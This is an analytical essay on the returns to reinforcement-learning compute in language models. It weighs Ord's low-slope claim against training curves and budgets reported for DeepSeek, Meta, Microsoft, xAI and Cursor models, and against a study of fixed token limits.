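R1-Zero fits Ord's view that the early gains from RL were nearly free. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining cost about $5.3 million and the RL run cost $202,000. The RL run was cheap enough that, even with a low slope, DeepSeek could afford to raise the model's AIME score from 15.6% to above o1's 74%.

The small cost of the RL run leaves out some of what made the gain possible. According to the supplement, the base model could produce plausible solutions for RL to select from because its pretraining data contained a large amount of mathematics and code. The supplement also acknowledges that web pages in that data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) recounts media reports from January 2025 that OpenAI researchers suspected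 DeepSeek of training R1 on OpenAI models' outputs. DeepSeek says it added no such data on purpose during the final phase of pretraining. Either way, RL started from a model already trained on a lot of reasoning, and the same 101,000 GPU-hours might have achieved much less on another base model.

Leaked test problems may also have inflated the model's scores. The pretraining data runs to July 2024, several months after that year's AIME. DeepSeek removed texts that shared any run of ten words or symbols with the test questions, including about six million in mathematics, but acknowledges that this kind of filter misses paraphrases. Leaks could have raised the score both before and after RL, so it is hard to tell whether they made the slope steeper or flatter.

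On the other reading, DeepSeek stopped too early to show what RL could do. R1-Zero's score was still rising late in the run, and the run used only 3.8% as much compute as pretraining, so the company could easily have afforded more. On Ord's curve, ten times more RL compute would have brought the AIME score to about 88%. Using as many GPU-hours on RL as on pretraining would have brought it to about 90%, while nearly doubling the cost of training the model. If RL had the inference slope, ten times more compute would have brought the score to 93%. The 88% and 93% forecasts differ by less than two questions on a 30-question test, so AIME could barely have distinguished them.

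The late rise is weak evidence that more compute would have kept helping, because it came with the higher length limit. Without that change, the curve might have levelled off around 71%. This fits DeepSeek's report that it ended R1's first RL stage near convergence, within a total budget of 41,000 GPU-hours for all of R1's stages. In ScaleRL, a run approached its ceiling and a larger limit on answer length raised that ceiling, so part of R1-Zero's long climb may also be due to its higher limit.

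DeepSeek-R1 shows that GRPO can remain stable through a long run on a large model, even though the GRPO recipe that Khatri and colleagues ran on an 8B model became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference copy, which keeps the model from drifting too far during training, with the latest version of the model. GRPO recipes evidently behave quite differently from one another at scale.

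### DeepSeek's later RL budgets

DeepSeek later spent more on RL. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its December report, puts the RL budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. DeepSeek describes "consistent performance improvements" as that budget grew over the preceding months and expects more compute to improve reasoning further. The company observed these gains firsthand, but the report doesn't plot reasoning scores against RL budget, so it doesn't show how much scores rose for a given increase in spending.

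The increase may also have been less than half an order of magnitude. If the comparison is with V3's original pretraining, 10% is about 266,000 GPU-hours, which is 2.6 times R1-Zero's run and 1.8 times the total for R1-Zero and R1. These multiples are minimums because the budget exceeded 10% by an unstated amount.

Scores rose more than Ord's slope would predict from such an increase. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond and V3.2 scored 82.4%. With a B of 0.30, that gain would take about eight times more RL compute. But DeepSeek had also continued pretraining on almost a trillion more tokens, changed how the model handles long texts, and trained V3.2 on answers from specialist models it had built for fields such as mathematics and programming, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the larger RL budget.

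V3.2 also scores about the same as Kimi K2 Thinking with fewer tokens. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 93.1% with an average of 16,000 tokens per answer, compared with 94.5% and 24,000 for Kimi. DeepSeek attributes this performance to its larger RL budget. That would count against the idea that RL improves scores only by making answers longer, but the two models also differ in base model and training data.

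DeepSeek gave up some accuracy on reasoning tests by keeping the standard V3.2 model's answers short. It trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, only on reasoning problems and penalised long answers less. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, Speciale scored 30.6% with 35,000 tokens per answer, while the standard model scored 25.1% with 21,000. Speciale's higher scores on the other reasoning tests also came with longer answers. Because the length penalty changed, Speciale is a poor test of what extra RL compute does by itself, although DeepSeek calls it the high-compute variant.

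More RL helped only when the tasks were suitable. DeepSeek built 1,827 artificial environments in which a model must use software tools, for instance to plan a trip within a budget. RL on these tasks substantially improved scores on three tests of tool use, even with the model's extended reasoning switched off. RL limited to programming and web search did not. A company could therefore spend ten times more on RL and see no gain on a given test if it trained on the wrong tasks.

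According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still uses GRPO to train specialists, with settings close to those of its earlier models. It has replaced the later RL stage, which trained a single model on all kinds of tasks together, with on-policy distillation. In this method, the final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists would give to each possible next token. This provides feedback at every token, so the stage that produces the final model avoids the sparse signal that Ord blames for RL's inefficiency.

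Later DeepSeek models will probably be harder to use as evidence of how much RL compute improves a model. In August 2026, the financial news site CFi.CN reported in *DeepSeek V4后训练优化显著 AI高性价比落地提速* that the final version of V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, had improved markedly through training after pretraining, with no change in its number of parameters. The final model learns from several specialists, each with its own RL run, so such an improvement could come from more RL, better specialists or better distillation. R1-Zero is easier to interpret because it has one base model, one RL stage and a published cost.

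## Straight-line training curves from Meta and Microsoft

In 2026 Meta and Microsoft each published RL curves that rise in a straight line when training steps are on a logarithmic axis. Both companies offer these lines as evidence that their RL scales well. But Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts also assumes a straight line, so the shape alone can't refute him. The slope is what matters, and a line that continues for many tenfold increases in steps has to be shallow because a score can rise by at most 100 points. A line that rises 30 points per tenfold increase can continue for only 3.3 such increases, while one that rises 15 points can continue for 6.7.

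### Muse Spark's curves

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced the first model from the company's Superintelligence Labs in April. One plot shows that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both grow log-linearly with the number of RL steps. Another shows accuracy rising on held-out problems. Meta concludes that RL made the model more reliable without narrowing its range of reasoning, and that the gains carry over predictably to new tasks.

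The most interesting result is the rise in Muse Spark's pass@16 on its training problems, because in the larger chess models of Shen and colleagues, pass@16 stayed nearly flat while pass@1 improved. However, practice on the same problems can raise both scores without helping on new ones.

The fact that pass@1 and pass@16 both rise in a straight line also suggests that the problems vary widely in difficulty. If the model solved every problem with the same probability p, pass@16 would be 1 − (1 − p)^16. Raising p from 1% to 10% would raise pass@16 from 15% to 81%. By the time p reached 30%, pass@16 would be above 99%, so it would flatten long before pass@1 did. For both to keep rising, the collection must include many problems that the model still almost never solves. A wide spread of difficulty also makes a curve shallower and straighter, so the straight line may be due as much to Meta's choice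 of problems as to its training method.

The announcement doesn't state how much a tenfold increase in RL training improves scores, or give the scores and step counts needed to calculate it. Meta is more specific about pretraining, saying its new recipe reaches the same capabilities as its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta claims log-linear growth only for the training problems. For the held-out problems, which matter more for Ord's claim, it says only that accuracy improves smoothly.

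Steps are an especially poor measure of compute for this model. Answers usually lengthen during RL, which makes a curve plotted against steps look too steep. But Meta penalised long thinking, and on some tests Muse Spark's answers grew, then shrank, then grew again. While answers were short, each step used less compute than the average earlier step, so that part of the curve would be steeper if Meta plotted it against FLOP. Without token counts, outsiders can't tell which effect was larger overall.

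### MAI-Thinking-1's climbs

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, gives more detail. The model is a mixture of experts with about 1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 35 billion for each token. Microsoft started RL from a model that had never been trained on worked reasoning and used no other company's model as a teacher. It trained separate specialists for science and mathematics (STEM), agentic coding, and helpfulness and safety, then combined them. In agentic coding, the model edits files and runs programs over many turns.

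The opening charts show the STEM specialist's scores on AIME 2025 and a hard subset of LiveCodeBench, and the coding specialist's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Microsoft describes the increases as log-linear over many thousands of steps. Ord's RL curves all came from AIME, so the programming charts are evidence that the pattern isn't limited to one mathematics exam.

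The final model, which combines the specialists, scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, 73.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 87.7% on LiveCodeBench. The individual specialists may have finished training with somewhat higher or lower scores. The LiveCodeBench score includes problems outside the hard subset. The report's text doesn't give starting scores or the total number of steps.

A rough estimate for AIME therefore has to rest on guesses. Suppose the climb started at 20% or 40% and took 5,000 steps, and place the starting score at step 5, because Microsoft updates the copy of the model that writes answers only once every five steps. That makes three tenfold increases in steps. The limit on answer length rose 16-fold during the climb. If the cost of a step rose by as much, compute grew by at most 4.2 tenfold increases. The last two columns give the average return over the same range of scores on S-curves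 with Ord's slopes:

| Assumed scores | Points per tenfold in steps | Points per tenfold in compute | Ord's RL slope | Ord's inference slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 97% | 25.7 | 18.3 | 11.0 | 22.0 |
| 20% to 90% | 23.3 | 16.7 | 13.5 | 27.1 |
| 40% to 97% | 19.0 | 13.6 | 10.2 | 20.4 |
| 40% to 90% | 16.7 | 11.9 | 13.3 | 26.6 |

Under most of these assumptions, the climb was steeper than Ord's RL slope, and in the first row it was fairly close to his inference slope. Doubling the number of steps would lower the 18.3 to 17.1, and counting from step 1 would lower it to 15.7, still well above 11.0. The slope falls below Ord's RL slope only when a high starting score is combined with a lower final score.

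If these guesses are about right, the climb looks more favorable to RL than R1-Zero's curve did. But the calculation attributes the whole gain to RL compute, and Microsoft changed many other things along the way.

### A climb joined from several runs

A later chart in the report shows the same STEM climb with its interruptions marked. Microsoft first limited answers to 8,000 tokens, then doubled the limit four times, to 128,000. Short limits saved compute early on, when the model seldom needed long reasoning. Because the limit changed, the start and end of the curve describe training under different conditions. In ScaleRL, a higher length limit raised the fitted ceiling by 3.5 points, and R1-Zero's score jumped when DeepSeek doubled its limit.

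Microsoft also replaced the base model during RL training, as newer ones became available. To carry progress over, it used self-distillation. It collected about a million correct answers the old model had written during RL, fine-tuned the new base model on them, and resumed RL. The new model began with most of the old one's skill, plus whatever its own pretraining had added. A count of RL steps doesn't include the fine-tuning or the new pretraining.

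The same procedure, fine-tuning a clean model on the good answers, rescued runs that collapsed. Early in the project, small numerical differences between the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model sometimes built up until the scores fell suddenly. Going back to an earlier checkpoint often didn't help, because the damage had begun many steps before the scores fell. These restarts became rarer as Microsoft improved its algorithm and infrastructure, so the training recipe was changing too.

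The training problems also got harder as the model improved, because Microsoft selected them by how often the model solved them. The model first made 16 attempts at each problem, and Microsoft dropped the problem unless between 5% and 80% of them succeeded. The model then made 128 attempts at each remaining problem, and Microsoft trained on it only if the success rate was between 10% and 80%. Each step used at most 12,000 answers, or about 94 problems, so 5,000 steps would have used no more than 470,000 problems. Microsoft had more than 5 million STEM problems, including over 550,000 in the most challenging portion, so it had little need to repeat problems, whereas ScaleRL did repeat them.

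The curve therefore reflects Microsoft's improved settings and base models as well as its longer training. Some of these changes, especially the new base models, make RL compute look more effective than it was. The collapses make it look less effective, because they used up steps without lasting progress, and a run that had the final base model from the beginning might have climbed faster.

The comparison with Ord's slope is fairer than this suggests, because the o3 chart also combines the training of two models. Both curves show the combined effect of more RL and everything else the company changed in the meantime. If Microsoft's return really was higher, that fits Epoch AI's view that methods have improved since o3, but it doesn't show that RL compute alone now returns more.

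### A late bend or a moving ceiling

Controlled runs flatten much sooner than these curves. Khatri and colleagues fitted a B of 1.70 to their longest run, which means a model goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain with only five times more compute. For that part of the curve to span a thousandfold increase, B would have to be about 0.40. If Microsoft's line really covers a thousandfold increase, the likely explanations are the same as for the o3 chart: a wide spread of difficulty that makes the curve shallow, or several steep curves joined together.

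If Microsoft's curve is a single shallow one, training stopped before the bend. If it is several curves joined together, about four like ScaleRL's would cover a thousandfold increase. Microsoft made enough changes for this to be possible, using five length limits and several base models. Engineers are also likely to change something when progress slows, which would remove the bends just as they start to appear.

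Joined curves seem the more likely explanation for Microsoft's straight line, because so much is known to have changed. Muse Spark is harder to judge because Meta doesn't describe any restarts or changes of base model.

A company could test this by keeping the old setup running whenever it makes a change. If the old run levels off while the new one climbs, the change was responsible for the continued gains. If both climb equally, extra compute was enough. A test that takes less compute is to fit an S-curve to the scores between two changes and see whether it predicts the next few, but a straight line and an S-curve fit a short stretch about equally well. The most informative test would be to repeat the whole run with the final base model, length limit and recipe from the first step. If that curve flattened early, it would show that the changes had kept the original line straight.

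Forecasts depend on which explanation is right. A company can extend the line by buying more chips if compute alone produces it. If the line depends on raising the ceiling, the company also needs a steady supply of improvements, and some of those have limits. For example, another 16-fold increase in Microsoft's answer limit would bring it to about 2 million tokens. AIME 2025 is no longer useful for testing the two explanations, since a model at 97% can gain only three more points.

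### Which curves companies publish

Companies choose which runs to show, on which tests, and where to end the chart. They are likely to stop or modify a run that flattens early, and unlikely to show it in a product announcement. Meta uses its plots to argue that its methods are ready for larger models, which it says are in development. The Muse Spark announcement doesn't give compute in GPU-hours or include recipes that failed, although ScaleRL, which some Meta researchers worked on, did both.

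Microsoft was more open than Meta, since it marked the restarts and described the collapses. But its two opening STEM charts average each score over three neighbouring checkpoints, which makes sudden drops look smaller, and none of the opening charts covers the helpfulness and safety specialist. Microsoft also gave no training curve for GPQA Diamond, where its finished model scored 84.2%, compared with 89.9% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It didn't simply chart its best results, though, since it included SWE-bench Verified, where its model also trailed Sonnet 4.6.

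This kind of selection probably makes published returns higher than typical ones. A low return in a company's own chart would therefore be stronger evidence for Ord than a high return is against him. *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, a Chinese-language review of Microsoft's report, points out that Microsoft also left out the compute budget of each training stage.

### How much compute Microsoft's RL used

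Without Microsoft's RL compute budget, it's hard to tell how close the company was to the point where scaling RL further becomes expensive. Its largest RL job used 4,864 chips, of which 4,096 only generated answers. *MAI-1*, a page of technical notes on Microsoft's models, estimates from the published efficiency figures that the main pretraining run took about 3.76 million GPU-hours. The RL job's 4,864 chips would take about 32 days to use as many GPU-hours, if an hour on these slightly newer chips counts the same. Microsoft doesn't say how long the job ran.

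A FLOP count suggests that the STEM climb used far less compute than the training before it. Suppose 5,000 steps used 12,000 answers each, with an average length of 20,000 tokens. That comes to 1.2 trillion tokens, compared with 33.6 trillion in Microsoft's pretraining and the further training that followed it. At 8 FLOP per token per active parameter in RL and 6 in pretraining, the climb would have used about 5% as much compute as that earlier training. Counting the discarded attempts and the other two specialists would raise that share. Starting from 5%, a tenfold increase in RL compute would make total training compute only about 1.4 times as large, so on these assumptions Microsoft still had room for one more such increase.

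## Grok 4 and the claim of RL at pretraining scale

DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used about 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, and Microsoft's STEM climb probably used a similarly small share of compute. xAI's *Grok 4* (July 2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, the company's cluster of 200,000 GPUs. If the description is accurate, Grok 4 was the first well-known model for which RL used a large share of the training compute.

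### What xAI claimed

The company also reported that new software and algorithms had made its training six times as compute-efficient, and that it had expanded its training problems from mostly mathematics and programming to many more fields where a program can check the answer. It wrote that performance rose smoothly over a run with more than ten times the compute "used previously".

Sources differ on whose earlier RL compute xAI was comparing Grok 4 with. In the launch video, transcribed in Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), a speaker said Grok 4 used ten times more RL compute than any other model. R&D World identifies him as xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, took the claim to be ten times Grok 3's RL compute. That version is the safest, because xAI knew how much compute it had used for Grok 3 but could only guess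 how much its rivals had used.

Elon Musk, the company's head, said in the same video that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, or a hundredfold in all. Another speaker explained that the first increase was in pretraining and the second in RL. If Grok 2 took 1 unit of compute, Grok 3 took about 10 units of pretraining and 1 of RL, and Grok 4 took 10 of each. On that reading, total compute grew about 20-fold from Grok 2 to Grok 4, and less than twofold from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

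The evidence that xAI used as much compute for RL as for pretraining is a bar chart from the launch video, in which the two parts of Grok 4's bar are about the same size. Ord wrote only that the chart suggested xAI had reached this level. His caution was sensible, because xAI didn't define what the bars represent.

Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, if the equal bars show GPU-hours, RL used half as many FLOP as pretraining. If they show FLOP, RL took about twice as many GPU-hours.

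It is also unclear whether the orange bar includes the compute used to generate answers. Leaving that out would omit about a quarter of the RL total if measured in FLOP. It could omit most of the total if measured in GPU-hours, since 4,096 of the 4,864 chips in Microsoft's largest RL job only generated answers.

### Outside estimates of the compute

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $490 million. Running 200,000 chips, that would take 51 days. Epoch AI started from what was known about Grok 3 and added an assumed increase based on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague". The estimate therefore can't independently confirm those statements.

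FLOP estimates don't settle the question either. Epoch AI has put Grok 4 at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, at the time the largest known training run, and its list of large models gives 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3. The difference, about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, leaves room for hardly any extra RL. But a difference between two rough estimates is unreliable, and the Grok 4 figures are hard to reconcile with each other. Doing 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million H100-hours would require each H100 to run at more than half of its top 16-bit speed, well above the range Epoch AI assumes for pretraining. Faster 8-bit arithmetic could explain this, but xAI hasn't given enough detail to tell.

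So "about equal" is a reasonable reading of the chart, but the choice of unit alone could make it wrong by perhaps a factor of two in either direction. The error would be larger if xAI left out generation.

### From Grok 3 to Grok 4

Grok 3 had a reasoning version, Grok 3 (Think), so comparing it with Grok 4 could in principle show what ten times more RL compute adds. The published scores make this comparison difficult.

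xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gives 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, but that is the most common answer among 64 attempts. With one attempt the model scored 77.3%, as Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* points out. From there, Ord's RL slope predicts 87% after a tenfold increase in RL compute, and his inference slope predicts 93%. The gap between the two predictions is less than two questions on a 30-question exam. xAI's headline AIME score for the new generation, 100%, belongs to Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model in parallel and lets them compare their work. It caps the gain from RL at 22.7 points, and either slope fits comfortably under that cap.

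Grok 3 (Think) scored 79.4% on LiveCodeBench, the programming test, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Grok 4 Various Things* lists the same score for Grok 4. The matching scores don't establish that there was no gain, because xAI tested Grok 3 on problems from October 2024 to February 2025 and Grok 4 on problems from January to May 2025. The newer problems may have been harder, and the two scores may also reflect different amounts of inference compute.

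Humanity's Last Exam had far more room for improvement. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* describes it as 2,500 questions from more than 100 disciplines. xAI used this test for its curve of score against training compute. According to the presenters, the score without tools rose from single digits to about a quarter of the questions. DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives the final score as 25.4%, and Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measured 24%.

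xAI gave the shape of this climb without saying how much compute it covers, and everything depends on that. On an S-curve with Ord's B of 0.30, going from 5% to 25.4% takes about 500 times more compute, and going from 9% takes about 60 times more. If xAI's curve covers only the last tenfold increase, the return was 16 to 20 points and RL did much better than Ord's slope. If it starts near the beginning of RL, two or three tenfold increases earlier, the climb is about what he would predict.

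A comparison with rival models, however, suggests that RL compute helps even less than Ord estimates. Without tools, OpenAI's o3 scored 21.0% on the exam and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6%. If Grok 4 had ten times more RL compute than any rival, the extra compute added only about 4 points over o3's score, where Ord's slope predicts nearly 14. But the three companies started from different base models, so the small gap could just as well mean that xAI's recipe was weaker, or that o3 was trained with more RL than xAI supposed.

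### What else changed between the two models

Grok 4 learned to use tools such as a web browser and a code interpreter during RL, while Grok 3 had only been told to use them. With tools, Grok 4's score on the exam rises from 25.4% to 38.6%. That 13-point gain is nearly as large as the one Ord's slope implies for ten times more RL compute, so only scores without tools belong in the comparison.

The sixfold efficiency gain also makes the size of the compute increase unclear. If it came on top of ten times more chip time, effective compute rose 60-fold, or 1.8 factors of ten, and a 15-point gain would be only about 8 points per tenfold increase. If xAI had already counted it in the tenfold figure, chip time rose only 1.7-fold.

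These changes make RL compute look more effective than it was, but the wider training data may make it look less effective. Compute used on problems from new fields probably did little for AIME scores, so RL compute for mathematics may have grown much less than tenfold. The starting point is also uncertain, because Grok 3 (Think) was still in training when xAI published its scores. The RL compute that xAI later multiplied by ten may have produced a better model than the one that scored 77.3%.

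The comparison therefore rules out, at most, a return above about 23 points on AIME, which nobody had proposed for that part of the scale.

Grok 4 Heavy offers a small check on Ord's inference slope. Musk said it used roughly ten times more inference compute. That raised the score on the text-only questions, with tools, from about 40% to 50.7%, about a third of the 30-point gain the slope predicts. As with R1-Zero's majority voting, running attempts in parallel seems to improve scores much less than Ord's slope predicts.

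### The cost of the next tenfold increase

Ord's cost argument needs only the chart. From equality, ten times more RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and the tenfold increase after that by nearly ten. The table applies this to Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4, split equally between the two stages. The last column uses a cluster of one million H100-equivalents, the size that Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives for Colossus 2:

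| RL relative to pretraining | Total cost | Increase in total | Time on a million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $270 million | | 6 days |
| 1 (Grok 4) | $490 million | 1.8x | 10 days |
| 10 | $2.7 billion | 5.5x | 56 days |
| 100 | $24.7 billion | 9.2x | 518 days |

If xAI's bars count FLOP rather than GPU-hours, RL already took two thirds of the GPU-hours, and the next tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total training cost by 7 instead of 5.5.

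These costs don't depend on how much RL improves the model, but the return on them does. Suppose the slope is 15 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. The tenfold step up to Grok 4's level then adds 58 points per tenfold increase in total cost, the next step adds 20, and the one after adds 16. With a slope of 30 points, all three rates double, but they fall in the same proportion. A company with a better recipe therefore still loses about two thirds of its return on total spending when its RL compute passes its pretraining compute.

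Ord estimates that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while total training costs at most doubled, and that the next millionfold increase would multiply the total by a million. If RL and pretraining compute start out equal, the multiple would be half a million, which is no more affordable.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) is more favourable to RL. It estimates that tripling the compute for post-training (all training after pretraining) is at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Ord's figures imply that RL needs three times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining for the same improvement. Part of the disagreement arises because Epoch AI compares different post-training methods at the same budget. In its example, switching to the new reasoning methods while keeping post-training at $2 million reduces the pretraining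 needed for the same performance from $200 million to $20 million, so the saving comes from a better method and not from more RL compute.

The two largely agree on cost. Epoch AI cited an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, but didn't expect that pace to last much more than a year.

### How much other companies spend on RL

At that pace, a company whose RL compute was 1% of its pretraining compute in September 2024 would have reached 100% in May 2025, two months before Grok 4. DeepSeek scaled more slowly, and its budget in December 2025 was above 10% of pretraining.

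The companies publicly reported to have used more compute on training after pretraining than on pretraining itself are not the ones that pretrain the largest models. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, builds its Composer models by training existing base models further. According to Digital Applied, a web consultancy, Cursor scaled up RL 20-fold for Composer 1.5 on the same base model as Composer 1, and post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. For Composer 2.5, which is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, Cursor reports that 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL".

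That 85% includes continued pretraining as well as RL. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes a phase of continued pretraining on code before RL began, and Composer 2.5 had one too. RL therefore used at most 5.7 times as much compute as the original pretraining.

| Model | RL relative to pretraining | Total after 10x more RL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.8% | 1.3x |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | more than 10% | more than 1.8x |
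| Grok 4 | about 100%, from the chart | 5.5x |
| Composer 1.5 | more than 100%, all post-training | more than 5.5x |
| Composer 2.5 | at most 570% | at most 8.7x |

The shares mix GPU-hours, money and unspecified compute, so only the large differences mean much. For OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, Ord could only guess.

Unlike xAI, Cursor didn't pay to pretrain its base model, Kimi K2.5, so it couldn't treat RL as a cheap addition to a larger pretraining bill. It paid for RL anyway, which suggests that RL can be worth its full cost, at least for a company that needs one kind of skill.

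### Whether cheap scaling has ended

Ord's forecast allowed for one or two more jumps from RL before the cheap increases in RL compute ran out. As a claim about cost, this follows almost directly from the arithmetic, since companies using 10% as much compute for RL as for pretraining had one cheap tenfold increase left, and those already using equal amounts had none.

Ten times Grok 4's RL compute would take about two months on Colossus 2, so an increase of that size is feasible on a cluster that already exists. A hundred times would take 17 months. Another sixfold efficiency gain like the one xAI reported would cut that to about three months, if it applied to the RL stage. The hundredfold increase therefore depends less on chips than on whether training recipes keep improving and whether there are enough problems to train on. xAI's presenters themselves said that as a model gets better,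 fewer problems are hard enough to teach it anything and still have answers that can be checked reliably.

Composer 2.5 shares its base checkpoint with Composer 2, so comparing them gives some indication of progress at this end of the scale. Scores rose from 61.7% to 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 73.7% to 79.8% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, and from 52.2% to 63.2% on the harder tasks in Cursor's own benchmark. On Ord's slope, gains of that size take three to five times more RL compute. Cursor doesn't give the actual increase in compute, but it reports using 25 times more synthetic tasks and a new method that gives the model feedback on individual mistakes within a long attempt. A model can therefore keep improving when most of its compute already goes into later training, but the gains are consistent with either a shallow or a steep slope.

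Cursor's next step looks closer to what one would expect from Ord's arithmetic. It is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute, instead of putting all the extra compute into RL on the same base model.

AI capabilities across the industry showed no visible slowdown by late 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Grok 3 mini scores 140 on it, which ranked 16th among the models Epoch AI tracked in June 2025 and now ranks 126th. Epoch AI's November 2026 newsletter put the record at 174, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the new record was above that trend.

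This is some evidence against an early end to progress, though not yet against Ord, whose latest forecast puts the slowdown in 2027 or later. It is much weaker evidence about how steeply scores rise with RL compute. Since 2024, companies have increased RL compute, but they have also pretrained better base models, found better recipes, collected harder problems, trained models to use tools and let them write longer answers. The gain of 14 points a year could come from a large return on RL compute, or from a small one plus the effects of these other changes.

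Grok 4 shows that compute and results can be only loosely connected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators didn't find the model markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, despite its record amount of pretraining. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had. If they are right, a chart of training compute omits something that improved its rivals' results.

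## Whether the gains depend on longer answers

None of the training curves so far can test Ord's claim about longer answers. Each plots a single score against RL compute, so it could look the same whether length produced all of the gain or none of it. During RL, a model usually gets better at reasoning and also writes more. R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands while its AIME score rose, and ScaleRL's ceiling was higher when the team allowed longer answers.

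To test whether the gains depend on longer answers, researchers save checkpoints during RL, test each one at several token limits, such as 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000, and plot its score against the number of tokens used. If a later checkpoint's curve follows the earlier one's and only extends further to the right, the extra RL compute raised scores only by making answers longer. If the later curve is higher, the model does better with the same number of tokens.

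Under the same limit of 32,000 tokens, though, one model may use 5,000 and another 30,000. A model that runs out of tokens before answering also usually scores zero, however close it was. The grid is therefore hard to interpret without the average answer length and the share of unfinished answers.

### Claude Sonnet with and without reasoning training

Ord's own evidence is his comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7. RL improved performance a little when answers were the same length, and answers up to 30 times as long improved it much more.

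The equal-length gains can also be measured in tokens saved. On MATH, using 30 times as many tokens added 28 points, or about 19 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, matching the 6 points from RL would take about twice as many tokens. By the same method, matching RL's gain would take about 1.4 times as many tokens on the mock AIME and at least 4 times as many on GPQA Diamond. These savings are modest for the whole step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model.

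The comparison assumes that Anthropic started from Sonnet 3.6. Ord took this assumption from Ho and Berg, who point out in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* that Anthropic called Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". Ord argues that if the real starting model was better than Sonnet 3.6, the gain from RL at equal length was even smaller. That is probably right, but a better starting model might also have made long reasoning more productive, in which case longer answers alone would not account for all 28 points.

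The split also depends on the answer length at which one compares the models. Ord uses the older model's length, and he has no score for that model with 30 times as many tokens. If the extra tokens would not have helped it, RL's gain at the longer length was the full 34 points. The 28 points required both the training and the tokens. Counting those points as a gain from inference makes sense when considering costs, because users pay for the tokens every time, but it doesn't mean the older model could have gained them by writing more.

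### Small models at fixed token limits

Researchers have since run the missing comparison on small open models. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tested three models with 4 to 5 billion active parameters before and after RL. All three could already reason at length. The largest effects came from Qwen3.5-4B, which they trained on mathematics with GRPO and a limit of 8,000 tokens, giving unfinished answers no reward. These are its scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME:

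| Token limit in the test | Before RL | After RL | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0% | 1.1% | +1 |
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% | +22 |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% | +41 |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% | +22 |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% | −9 |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% | −22 |

RL raised the score by 41 points at the token limit used in training but lowered it by 22 points at the highest limit. The same reversal appeared in all 18 main runs, which covered three models, two training limits for each model and three random seeds. With 64,000 tokens available, the original Qwen model used 27,000 on average, while the RL-trained one used about 6,000.

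Some of the gain from RL at low token limits came from finishing answers within the limit. At 8,000 tokens, the original model failed to finish 95% of its AIME answers. Zavidnyi and colleagues cut off its reasoning at the limit and prompted it for an answer, to see what it could have answered. At 4,000 tokens, this added 9 points on AIME, whereas RL with a 4,000-token training limit had added 35. Most of that gain therefore came from doing more useful reasoning within the same limit. On GPQA Diamond, prompting for an answer added 56 points, so the original model had often already worked out the answer and kept reasoning.

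The loss at high limits was harder to undo. Zavidnyi and colleagues removed the trained model's answer, appended "Wait" and made the model continue, up to four times, but its AIME score at the 64,000-token limit didn't change. They attribute the loss to how training treated answers that hit the limit. When they changed training so that the model could give a short answer at that point instead of scoring zero, the loss at 64,000 tokens shrank to 2 points, but the gain at 8,000 tokens disappeared.

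These results rule out the strongest version of Ord's claim, that RL can't do much without longer answers. They also show how much a high score can depend on length, since the trained model could no longer reach the original model's best result. But they come from comparing a model before and after one short run, so they don't show what ten times more RL compute would do at a fixed length.

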